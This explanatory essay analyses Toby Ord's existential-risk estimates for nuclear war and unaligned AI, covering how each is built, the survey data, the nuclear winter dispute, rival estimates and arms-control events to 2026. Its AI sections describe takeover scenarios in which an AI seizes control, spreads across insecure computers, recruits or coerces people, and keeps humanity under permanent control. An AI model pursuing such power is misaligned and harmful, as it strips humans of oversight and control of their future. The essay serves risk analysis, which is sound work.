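# Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk from nuclear war and from unaligned AI

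## What Ord's two figures measure

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord examines the natural and man-made dangers that could end humanity's long-term future. Table 6.1 gives his best guess at the chance that each danger will do so within the next hundred years. He puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from human values.

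### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Both figures estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Such a catastrophe can take three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation everywhere, or an unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". The loss is permanent in all three, and Ord writes in the book's introduction that even new dark ages would not meet this standard.

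Suppose a full-scale nuclear war killed five billion people, first by blast and fire and then by famine. It would be far worse than any past disaster, but it would not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if the survivors and their descendants rebuilt something like modern civilisation over the following centuries. It would be one if humanity died out or never managed to rebuild.

Ord cites the Black Death as a reason to think recovery is likely. It killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the 14th century, and civilisation in the affected regions faltered and then recovered. He takes this as some evidence that civilisation would survive a similar death rate worldwide. The parallel is loose, because the plague did not damage fields or buildings or change the weather.

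Ord draws the line at permanence for a moral reason that goes back to Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher he calls his mentor. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the bigger moral difference between peace and the first war. According to The New York Review of Books' review of Ord's book, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the death of the last 1 percent would also rule out everyone who might have lived afterwards.

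The definition has a large effect on the numbers. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had about a 1 in 2 chance of collapse this century, three times Ord's total of 1 in 6 for all risks. When Lofthouse asked about the difference in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020), Ord replied that Rees had counted collapses after which "things might pick up". Ord added that, from speaking to Rees, he thought Rees would put the chance of extinction below 1 in 6.

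Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* sets out several other definitions, including one that counts only extinction and others based on how much value the future loses. Both of Ord's figures would be lower if they counted only extinction. The nuclear figure would exclude every case in which survivors live on without civilisation, and the AI figure would exclude every case in which people live on under machines they can't dislodge.

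Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he explains this with the example of an asteroid. The critical time is the last point at which people could still have launched a deflection mission or begun to stockpile food. So "within the next hundred years" means that humanity passes the point of no return in that time.

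### The table

The two figures sit among about a dozen others, which range over eight orders of magnitude.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks (such as dystopias and nanotechnology) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
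| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All risks together** | **1 in 6** |

The rows add up to about 19 percent. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is about 18 percent, close to Ord's 1 in 6. Unaligned AI makes up a little over half of the sum, and nuclear war about half of one percent of it.

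It isn't entirely clear which scenarios Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI covers. His main scenario is an AI system that seizes control of the future, which he calls the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions people gradually handing over power to machines, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, wrote in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that he could not tell from the book whether the estimate includes these two. Aird also listed other possibilities, including systems with good aims that make mistakes, and systems that cause disaster indirectly by destabilising nuclear strategy. If Ord left such cases out, his estimate of the total risk from AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

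### One person's credences

Ord's numbers are his own credences, or degrees of belief stated as probabilities. He writes that by the probability of a catastrophe he means "the credence humanity should have that it will occur", given the best available evidence, and his numbers are his attempt to judge what that credence should be. They are not measured frequencies, because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so there are no past cases to count.

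Ord keeps these estimates separate from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book. For example, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hits the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 1.5 million, and they can support that number with a catalogue of orbits. But his estimate of the existential risk from asteroids also depends on whether humanity would survive the impact, perhaps on stockpiled food, which is a matter of judgement. The estimates for nuclear war and AI have no comparable data to start from.

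Ord gave numbers because he thought readers would want to know what he believed, though he did not claim that the few pages he spends on a danger would compel anyone to accept his number. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on the subject and describe the dangers only in words. A reader who hears that a risk is serious can't tell whether he means one in a million, roughly the kind of risk for which people fasten a seatbelt, or something far higher.

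In the caption to the table, Ord warns that the estimates show only the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That gives a range from about 1 in 3,000 to 3 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 for unaligned AI. Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, but with errors of that size it could be anywhere from about 11 to 900 times as high.

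Aird's first reaction to the margin was "Only a factor of 3?!" He wondered, half joking, whether Ord meant that the figures could be off by a factor of ten to fifty. On reflection, he thought people may reasonably remain unsure of even the order of magnitude of an existential risk after years of research, though this varies by risk, since asteroids have decent models and a good deal of data. He also pointed out that an estimate that is already high can be too high by a larger factor than it can be too low. For example, the true risk from AI could be a hundredth of Ord's figure, but it can't be a hundred times as large.

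A commenter posting as MichaelStJules replied that the factor of three follows from the way Ord rounds. Many of the figures are powers of ten, and rounding a belief to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes it by at most a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.16. For example, a belief of 1 in 2,000 becomes 1 in 1,000, while a belief of 1 in 5,000 becomes 1 in 10,000. Saying that a figure is right to the order of magnitude therefore means the same as saying that it is right within a factor of about three.

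Aird accepted the arithmetic but kept his objection, and he was right to. The rounding explains why Ord wrote three rather than two or ten, but Aird doubted how well the evidence supported the estimates, which is a separate matter from how finely Ord reported them. He was especially surprised because Ord had argued, in the book and in earlier papers, that people should allow for model uncertainty, the chance that the model behind an estimate is wrong or leaves out something important. Aird noted that the caption can also be read more loosely. Perhaps Ord meant that an error of a factor of three would not surprise him at all and that larger errors were possible too.

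The same commenter doubted that anyone could call such figures accurate or inaccurate. Forecasters earn trust through calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events they give a 10 percent chance should happen. Ord's table has too few events for that test, most of them are improbable, and their outcomes won't be known for decades. Aird replied that a credence can still be more or less reasonable given the evidence, and that critics can examine how someone arrived at it. Critics can test Ord's figures for nuclear war and unaligned AI only in this way.

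In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated his estimates of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, and said that he had rounded his figures, "usually to the nearest factor of 10". He judged that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote *The Precipice* and that the picture on AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers because none of the old ones had "moved that far".

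### The response already in the figures

Ord's estimates already allow for the efforts he expects humanity to make as the dangers grow, whereas many forecasts of danger assume that people will go on giving the problem about as much attention as they do now. He told Wiblin and colleagues that without any such increase in effort, his best guess for the total risk would be about 1 in 3, twice the published 1 in 6. He compares this to a game of Russian roulette that humanity approaches with two bullets in the revolver, one of which it will probably remove before pulling the trigger.

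Ord gave two reasons for expecting a response. He thinks the power of AI and biotechnology will become impossible to ignore as they mature, and that near misses will alarm people who had paid no attention. He also thinks the arguments for concern are strong enough to persuade the public if someone makes them well. He preferred the all-things-considered figure partly because that is what people normally mean by a probability, and partly because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that spending on safety stays level, or that it keeps growing at its present rate.

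Ord does not say how much each risk contributes to the doubling from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3, but most of it must come from the larger risks. The total rises by almost seventeen percentage points, and even a tenfold rise in the nuclear figure would add less than one. When the interviewers asked what efforts he had in mind, he talked about unaligned AI and engineered pandemics. His 1 in 10 for AI is therefore the risk he expects to remain after a good deal of safety work. Critics who think it should be lower because researchers and governments will react must argue that they will react more than Ord already expects.

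### A common misreading

Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 is his estimate of the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next century, not the chance that a nuclear war occurs. If it were the chance of war, the world could expect one nuclear war every 100,000 years, and nothing in the book suggests that he thinks war is that unlikely. He opens the book with 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the captain of a Soviet submarine that American warships were harassing ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, but Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and refused. Ord thinks that firing the torpedo would most likely have led to nuclear retaliation and then full-scale war.

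The figure in the table is the product of two chances:

P(existential catastrophe from nuclear war) = P(nuclear war) × P(existential catastrophe, given nuclear war)

The second term is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. Very different pairs of terms can give the same product. With invented numbers, a 1 in 10 chance of war and a 1 in 100 chance that the war permanently ruins humanity's prospects give 1 in 1,000, and so do a 1 in 2 chance of war and a 1 in 500 chance of permanent ruin. Someone can therefore estimate the existential risk at 1 in 1,000 and still think nuclear war is fairly likely. Ord has said that he didn't rate the risk higher partly because there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war, with the arsenals of the time, to human extinction. That is a reason to make the second term small, but it doesn't affect the chance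 of war.

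## How the nuclear figure is built

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord built his 1 in 1,000 from two rough numbers. He gave a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century, an all-out exchange between states with large arsenals, and a 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential:

5% × 2% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had expected the risk to be higher and lowered his estimate while researching his book. By his estimates, a full-scale nuclear war would have a one in fifty chance of destroying humanity's long-term prospects.

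### Extinction and collapse

Ord explained more about the 2 percent in an online comment in May 2024. For many risks, including nuclear war, he had assumed that direct extinction and the collapse of civilisation contributed about equally. A collapse was something like ten times as likely as direct extinction, but humanity had a 90 percent chance of recovering from it. For these proportions to add up to 2 percent, a full-scale war must have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and a 10 percent chance of causing a collapse, with one collapse in ten being permanent:

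5% × (1% + 10% × 10%) = 0.1%

This equation combines two statements that Ord made four years apart, and they don't fit together well. In the interview he defined collapse as the end of civilisation everywhere, a return to the world of 15,000 years ago, and said it was "very hard to see how nuclear war could get you to that level". A 10 percent chance seems high for an outcome he found so hard to imagine. He may have had a milder collapse in mind in 2024, or most of the 10 percent may be an allowance for dangers that nobody has thought of.

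The chance of recovery is the least certain number in the equation. Ord told the interviewers that some people put it at 99.9 percent and others at only 10 percent, and that there was very little information about it. If the other numbers stay fixed, the total falls to about 1 in 2,000 with the first figure and rises to 1 in 200 with the second. Ord was somewhat reassured that civilisation had arisen independently more than five times. Wiblin replied that there had been only one industrial revolution, so survivors who fell back to the technology of 1500 might never regain what they had lost. Ord agreed that this deserved more discussion, though his own estimate concerns a deeper collapse than the one Wiblin described.

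### Why 2 percent is low but not zero

The main known way a nuclear war could threaten people far from the fighting is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. Ord thought this was fairly plausible and very severe, but the opinions of the people who study it persuaded him that it probably wouldn't cause extinction. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped introduce the idea in the 1980s, had believed that it could. Ord thought current researchers were the people most likely to hold extreme views about the danger, yet he found that none of them suggested it could cause extinction, and when asked, they said they didn't see how it would.

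Ord's other reason was geography. New Zealand and south-east Australia have long coastlines and plenty of fish, and New Zealand is an unlikely target. People there might be unable to buy microprocessors from China, but Ord saw no clear reason why their industrial society would stop working. Radioactive fallout was the main fear during the Cold War, but he said that even the arsenals of that period could not have produced enough to threaten extinction.

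Ord kept the estimate above zero partly because arsenals might grow. A state that expected to lose 99 percent of its weapons in a surprise attack might build a hundred times as many, and with arsenals of that size, fallout could become an extinction risk. He also worried about effects that nobody has discovered. Scientists did not propose nuclear winter until 38 years into the nuclear age, and other such mechanisms could exist. These remaining possibilities were his main concern, so the 2 percent mostly reflects uncertainty about what is still unknown.

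### Testing the 5 percent

A 5 percent chance of war over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.05 percent a year, or 1 in 2,000. Several forecasts can be compared with this figure, but they cover different events.

The largest survey of nuclear experts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Both groups estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among experts, 1 percent among superforecasters and 10 percent among a sample of the American public.

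Williams and colleagues also list earlier surveys. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 11 nuclear experts about any use of nuclear weapons in combat. The Lugar Survey of 2005 asked 79 security experts about a nuclear attack in the next ten years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 12 experts and 88 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth.

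| Source | Event | Forecast | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war within 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| Tetlock's survey, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Lugar Survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the population by at least 10% by 2100 | Experts 8%, superforecasters 4% | Experts 0.11%, superforecasters 0.05% |
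| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% | Experts 0.25%, superforecasters 0.05% |

The tournament's question comes closest to Ord's, because only a very large war could kill 800 million people. Its superforecasters estimated almost exactly his annual rate, and its few experts estimated about twice that rate.

The 2024 study covers a wider range of wars. If the experts' annual rate held for a century, the chance of a war with 10 million deaths would be about 22 percent. But the experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts, and three of these (the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran) would not normally lead to an all-out exchange between large arsenals. If the other two, Russia against NATO and China against the United States, account for two-fifths of the risk, the figure falls to about 9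 percent, and some of those wars would also stop short of a full exchange. Ord's 5 percent is therefore close to the estimate implied by the superforecasters' answers and somewhat below the one implied by the experts'.

President Kennedy's odds for the Cuban Missile Crisis are much harder to reconcile with Ord's 5 percent. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said that the chance of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him between one in three and even. He was talking about a single crisis, and the war might have ended before either side used most of its weapons. But if a crisis of this kind has a one in three chance of ending in full-scale war, Ord's 5 percent implies at most a 15 percent chance of another one in the next hundred years, even though the first eighty years of the nuclear age produced at least one. Kennedy was guessing at Soviet intentions,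 and his number deserves less weight than a careful survey, but anyone who accepts it should find 5 percent too low.

The annual rate matters a great deal over a century. If the chance of full-scale war were 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a hundred years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of war. Multiplying that by Ord's 2 percent gives an existential risk of about 1.3 percent, thirteen times his estimate. None of the surveys supports so high a rate for full-scale war. It is closer to forecasts of any nuclear detonation in war. In January 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 at 29 percent, or about 1.3 percent a year. Using that rate in Ord's formula would require lowering the 2 percent as well, because most of those detonations would not start a full-scale war.

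### Testing the 2 percent

Whether a nuclear war causes a nuclear winter depends on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.

Research groups disagree sharply about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), contrasts two of their papers. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that fires would make less soot and spread it less widely, with milder results. The researcher Vasco Grilo compared estimates from the two sides and found that one gave almost seventy times as much stratospheric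 soot per kiloton of explosive yield as the other.

This dispute has a limited effect on Ord's 2 percent figure. Even under the higher estimate, around 3 billion people would survive. If the lower estimate is right, nuclear winter adds little to the risk, but the possibilities that worried Ord most, larger arsenals and undiscovered mechanisms, would remain.

Congress asked for an independent review of the science, published as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, and noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands. It found that nobody knows well how much material in a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would emit or how high the smoke would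 rise. These uncertainties compound at each step from the explosion to the harvest, and the committee concluded that they prevent precise estimates of any given war's outcome. It recommended running the same scenarios through different models and comparing the results.

Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that existing studies largely agree that the whole planet will cool substantially if large amounts of soot reach the upper atmosphere. They disagree on whether that much soot would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a credible first strike affects their judgement, though he accepts that many of the uncertainties they point to are real. A United Nations panel is due to publish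 its own study in 2027.

All four of the committee's scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere, which fits Ord's point about New Zealand. ÓhÉigeartaigh also judges that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. This evidence supports a small second term, but it isn't enough to distinguish 2 percent from 0.2 percent. Half of Ord's 2 percent also depends on whether the survivors of a collapse would rebuild, which soot and crop models don't cover.

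### Grilo's six in a trillion

Grilo, a contractor for a charity that studies how to feed people after global disasters, argued in 2024 that Ord had greatly overestimated the danger. He put the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about six in a trillion, for the years 2025 to 2050. He reached this by combining two estimates. For one of them he multiplied three numbers:

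- a 1.31 percent chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war, which he took from the Metaculus forecast
- a 4.22 percent chance that the world then can't grow enough food, which came from a simulation with a million runs that varied the number of detonations, the share aimed at cities and the soot they produce
- a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that a food shortage on that scale leads to extinction, which he based on the million years that a mammal species typically lasts

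The product, 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, is one of his two estimates. For the other, he used historical data on deaths in war to derive a 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance each year that a war of any kind wipes out humanity. He then took the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product.

Grilo calculated that Ord's figures imply an annual chance of extinction 843,000 times as high as his own estimate. They nearly agree on the chance of a catastrophic war. Grilo's first two numbers multiply to an annual chance of about 0.055 percent for a war that leaves the world short of food, and Ord's annual rate for full-scale war is about 0.05 percent. They disagree much more about the chance that such a war kills everyone. Ord's numbers imply a 1 percent chance, ten thousand times Grilo's 1 in 1,000,000. Averaging his result with the war data then lowers Grilo's estimate by a further factor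 of 93.

Both steps are open to question. The lifespan of a typical mammal species indicates how often species die out in an ordinary year, which is a poor guide to the risk of extinction during a worldwide famine. Grilo checked his number against a guess by Luke Oman, a co-author of a 2007 study of nuclear winter, who put the chance of extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a war that sent 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Grilo considered this compatible with his figure because his threshold for a food shortage was only 84 million tonnes. The geometric mean also pulls the answer towards the smaller estimate. Someone who gave each method an even chance of being right would take the ordinary average, which is 47 times as high.

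A broader objection is that Grilo's estimate leaves too little room for model uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his method is badly wrong and that Ord's figure for extinction is right. That possibility alone would contribute about five in a billion a year, more than 800 times Grilo's total of six in a trillion. To defend that total, he would need to be confident that the chance of such an error is no more than about one in a million. Ord had made the underlying point in the interview when he said that scientists could rule out extinction if they knew a nuclear winter would kill only a certain number of people, and that extinction is a worry because they remain uncertain.

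Grilo anticipated the objection. He agreed that people should distrust a model that gives so low a probability, but argued that history makes extinction through war look astronomically unlikely and that unknown factors could lower the risk as easily as raise it. But an estimate that close to zero can rise much further than it can fall, so these factors don't cancel out. His criticism still counts against Ord's 1 percent chance of direct extinction, which is at least a hundred times Oman's guess and rests mostly on mechanisms that nobody has identified.

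Extinction is also only half of Ord's estimate. The other half is collapse, which Grilo did not model, though he thought humanity would be extremely likely to recover from it. He argued that extinction in a nuclear war would probably not be an existential catastrophe, since another intelligent species could evolve later. Ord's definition counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe whatever comes afterwards.

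### Nuclear risk since 2020

In February 2024, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen, for several reasons. In the book he had called war between great powers this decade "almost unthinkable". Since then Russia had invaded Ukraine, both Russia and the United States had made nuclear threats, and calls for a no-fly zone had raised the prospect of direct fighting between them. Funding for arms control work had collapsed after the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 percent of it, left the field. And New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, would expire in February 2026 with no replacement in sight. Ord thought stockpiles would then most likely start to grow, after falling since 1986.

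The invasion affects the chance of war. Larger arsenals would affect the second number too, since Ord's reassurance about extinction applied only to existing arsenals. But a modest change in either number would hardly show in a figure he rounded so heavily. For example, doubling the chance of war to 10 percent would give 1 in 500, which is within his factor-of-three margin.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* reports that inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for another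 year. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response to the offer. No treaty then capped the two largest arsenals, for the first time in more than half a century. Trump wanted a better deal that included China, but the Associated Press (2026) reported that China had refused.

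Within a week, Russia said it would stay inside the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). That promise is voluntary and includes no inspections. Talks on a successor treaty had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

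On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not commit to cutting their arsenals.

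## How the AI figure is built and where the hundredfold gap comes from

Ord built his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI in the same interview. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there was about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the next hundred years. If they did, he saw an 80 percent chance that humanity would come through still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20 percent chance that it would not:

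50% × 20% = 10%, or 1 in 10

### The 50 percent

Ord took the first number, the chance of smarter-than-human AI this century, largely from surveys. He said that the typical AI expert put it at about 50 percent and that the public gave about the same answer. His own knowledge of the field supported a similar number, and he thought anyone with a wildly different one had to explain why. *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes a passage of the book in which he starts from the overall view of experts that there is "something like a one in two chance" of AI agents that outperform humans in almost every task.

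The survey forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In the survey Ord cites in his book, AI researchers on average gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Ord acknowledges in a footnote that the researchers who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a date of 2138. His estimates cover the century ending in about 2120, so the question about tasks implies a chance above 50 percent in that period, and the question about occupations implies a chance below it.

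### The 20 percent

Ord based his AI estimate on an argument about humanity's position, not on a survey. People control their future, and the future of much other life on Earth, in a way that blackbirds and orangutans don't. He attributes this control to human intelligence and to people's ability to communicate, learn and work together across generations. A more intelligent system would take away the advantage that gave humans this control.

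His other reason was that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and weren't very hopeful. He therefore found it hard to put the chance of success above 80 percent. Robert Wiblin added that it is odd to be 95 percent sure of a good outcome from a powerful technology that doesn't exist yet and whose workings nobody knows. Ord agreed that this was a strong claim, though not an unreasonable one.

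Arden Koehler, another of the interviewers, pointed out that a 20 percent chance of disaster also sounds like a strong claim, because the disaster would come from people's own actions and almost nobody would want it. Ord partly agreed, since one would hope that nobody would finish building a system that was obviously dangerous. But he said that states had built nuclear arsenals for strategic reasons, knowing what the weapons could do. He also expected the evidence about AI to stay unclear, so that some developers would put the risk at 50 percent and others at 2 percent, and those with the low estimates would go ahead.

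Ord also had to explain how software could take control of anything. He pointed out that Hitler and Stalin each started as one person and gained command of a large share of the world's military power by getting other people to act for them. An AI system might spread to millions of poorly secured computers and pay, threaten or persuade people to do its physical work. In the book he sketches a system that builds a criminal network this way until it rivals a nation state.

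### A factor of ten at each step

| | Chance of the triggering event within 100 years | Chance that the event destroys humanity's potential | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI more intelligent than humanity | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| **AI figure divided by nuclear figure** | **10** | **10** | **100** |

One factor of ten in the gap comes from the triggering events, because Ord thinks smarter-than-human AI is about ten times as likely as full-scale nuclear war. Governments with nuclear weapons have strong reasons to avoid such a war, while companies and governments are spending heavily to build more capable AI. If Ord thought the two events were equally likely, with full-scale war raised to the likelihood he gives AI, his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war would be 1 percent, and the gap would shrink to tenfold.

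The other factor of ten depends on what happens after the event. Ord divides a catastrophe into three stages: something dangerous has to arise, spread over the whole world and then destroy humanity or its potential. The last stage is hard for a disease, which must reach people in remote places and on submarines. It is also hard for nuclear war, because places such as New Zealand would probably survive and no one would be trying to kill the survivors. Wiblin pointed out that an AI system seeking control would act on purpose. It would have a reason to deal with anyone who could still resist, and it could destroy humanity's potential without killing them.

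Ord agreed that this intent makes the later stages easier to see, but only "at some very high level". An AI system could also try to take control and fail. The argument shows why the second number should be higher for AI than for nuclear war, but it doesn't show that it should be ten times higher.

Ord's factor-of-three margins allow a ratio anywhere from about 11 to 900, but the extremes require his two estimates to be wrong in opposite directions. If he has overestimated both risks by a factor of three, the ratio is still 100.

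Ord was relaxed about even larger disagreements. He told Wiblin and colleagues that an estimate of 2 percent for AI was "just not all that different, really" from his own 10 percent, because so much depends on judgement and the right response would be similar. In the book he writes much the same about an estimate of 1 in 100. Converting the probabilities to odds shows what he means. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and 2 percent is 1 to 49. Evidence about five times as likely to appear if AI is safe as if it is dangerous would move someone from 10 percent to 2 percent. Moving from 10 percent to 1 percent would take evidence about eleven times as likely.

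The comparison with nuclear war is less forgiving. At 2 percent for AI the ratio is 20, and at 1 percent it is 10.

### What the AI figure covers

Ord said in the interview that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". He doubted that an AI system would want to kill everyone, even if it had gone badly wrong, because humans might be the most interesting thing it had access to. It might keep people alive for its own purposes. Humanity's future would then be a small part of what it could have been, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

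The hundredfold gap therefore compares existential risks, not extinction risks alone. About half of Ord's nuclear figure, or 1 in 2,000, is the risk of direct extinction. He gives no such share for AI, and the ratio between the two extinction risks depends heavily on it. That ratio is still 100 if half of the AI catastrophes he has in mind kill everyone, but 20 if a tenth of them do.

The boundary between the two rows of his table is also unclear. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird was unsure about the case of an AI system that upsets nuclear deterrence as a side effect of its normal work. A war that began this way could belong to either row. Ord's breakdown suggests that it belongs under nuclear war, because a warning system that misreads a radar signal doesn't need to be more intelligent than humanity. Moving such wars from the nuclear row to the AI row could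 remove a large part of the nuclear figure, but it would hardly change the AI figure. Adding even the whole nuclear risk would only raise the AI figure from 10 percent to 10.1 percent.

Aird's other cases matter more for the AI row. He tentatively thought that deliberate misuse, honest mistakes by well-meaning systems, and systems built around the wrong idea of human values might each add substantially to the risk from AI systems that seize power.

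In the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (November 2025), Ord described a wider set of four dangers: a takeover by an AI system with its own goals, a takeover by a person who uses AI, AI advice that helps someone make a weapon such as an engineered virus, and a gradual loss of human control as AI systems earn a growing share of the world's money. He said he didn't know which was worst, and that some remedies for one would make another worse. He did not say which of them his old figure covered. The third overlaps with engineered pandemics, which have their own row in the table.

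### A rival estimate of 1 in 2,000

A pseudonymous reviewer argued in 2020 that Ord had greatly overestimated the risk from AI. The reviewer accepted a 50 percent chance of AI that outperforms humans in essentially all activities this century, and then split Ord's second number into three steps, each with a 10 percent chance:

- the AI gains enough power to usurp humanity
- it has a reason to do so
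- it drives humanity extinct or keeps control permanently

50% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000

The reviewer's estimate is a two-hundredth of Ord's. The whole difference comes from the second factor, which the reviewer puts at 0.1 percent and Ord at 20 percent. The lower estimate also reverses the ranking of the two risks, making unaligned AI half as dangerous as Ord thinks nuclear war is.

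The reviewer gave a separate argument for each step. On power, human intelligence has barely changed in 10,000 years, but cooperation and institutions have greatly increased human power. Hitler and Stalin took over existing governments through political skill and personal loyalty, and a system without a body might find it hard to inspire such loyalty. On motive, Ord's argument assumes a system that tries to maximize its reward, but people often settle for what is good enough, and AI might too. The first advanced AI might also be a computer simulation of a human brain, which people could bring up with human values. On permanence, an intelligent system might change its goals over time, as people do, and later treat humans better.

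The most useful reply came from a commenter who put numbers on the same steps. The commenter saw no reason why an AI system couldn't deal with people through a screen, as most office workers were doing that year. Even if intelligence alone doesn't bring power, the commenter argued, the argument still holds if some other ability does and AI has a fair chance of coming to exceed humans at it. The commenter put the chance that AI control would last at 99 percent, because a system so badly misaligned that it had subjugated humanity would be very unlikely to let people go.

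For a single AI system that overpowers everyone, the commenter's numbers gave about 1 percent. The commenter thought it more realistic to imagine many AI systems that wanted power and coordinated to take it:

80% × 10% × 99% = about 8%

The reply is strongest on permanence. The reviewer's 10 percent applies after an AI system has gained the power to dominate humanity and used it, and by then people would have few ways to regain control. Changing only that number to 99 percent raises the reviewer's total to about 1 in 200, five times Ord's nuclear figure. The disagreement about power and motive is harder to settle. The reviewer gave good reasons to think that intelligence doesn't automatically bring control, but not for the figure of 10 percent, and the commenter's figures are guesses too.

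### Ord's later views on AI

When Ord wrote the book, the leading AI systems were agents that learned to win games by trial and error, called reinforcement learning. His main scenario involved a far more capable agent of this kind. In his February 2024 talk, Ord said language models had weakened this scenario. They are not inherently agents, so it doesn't directly apply to them. They have also been trained on vast amounts of human writing, much of it about how people judge each other, whereas the game-playing systems were given no information about human values. He said the difficulty was now "making them care" about those values. He also thought language models' abilities might level off near the human level because they learn from human text.

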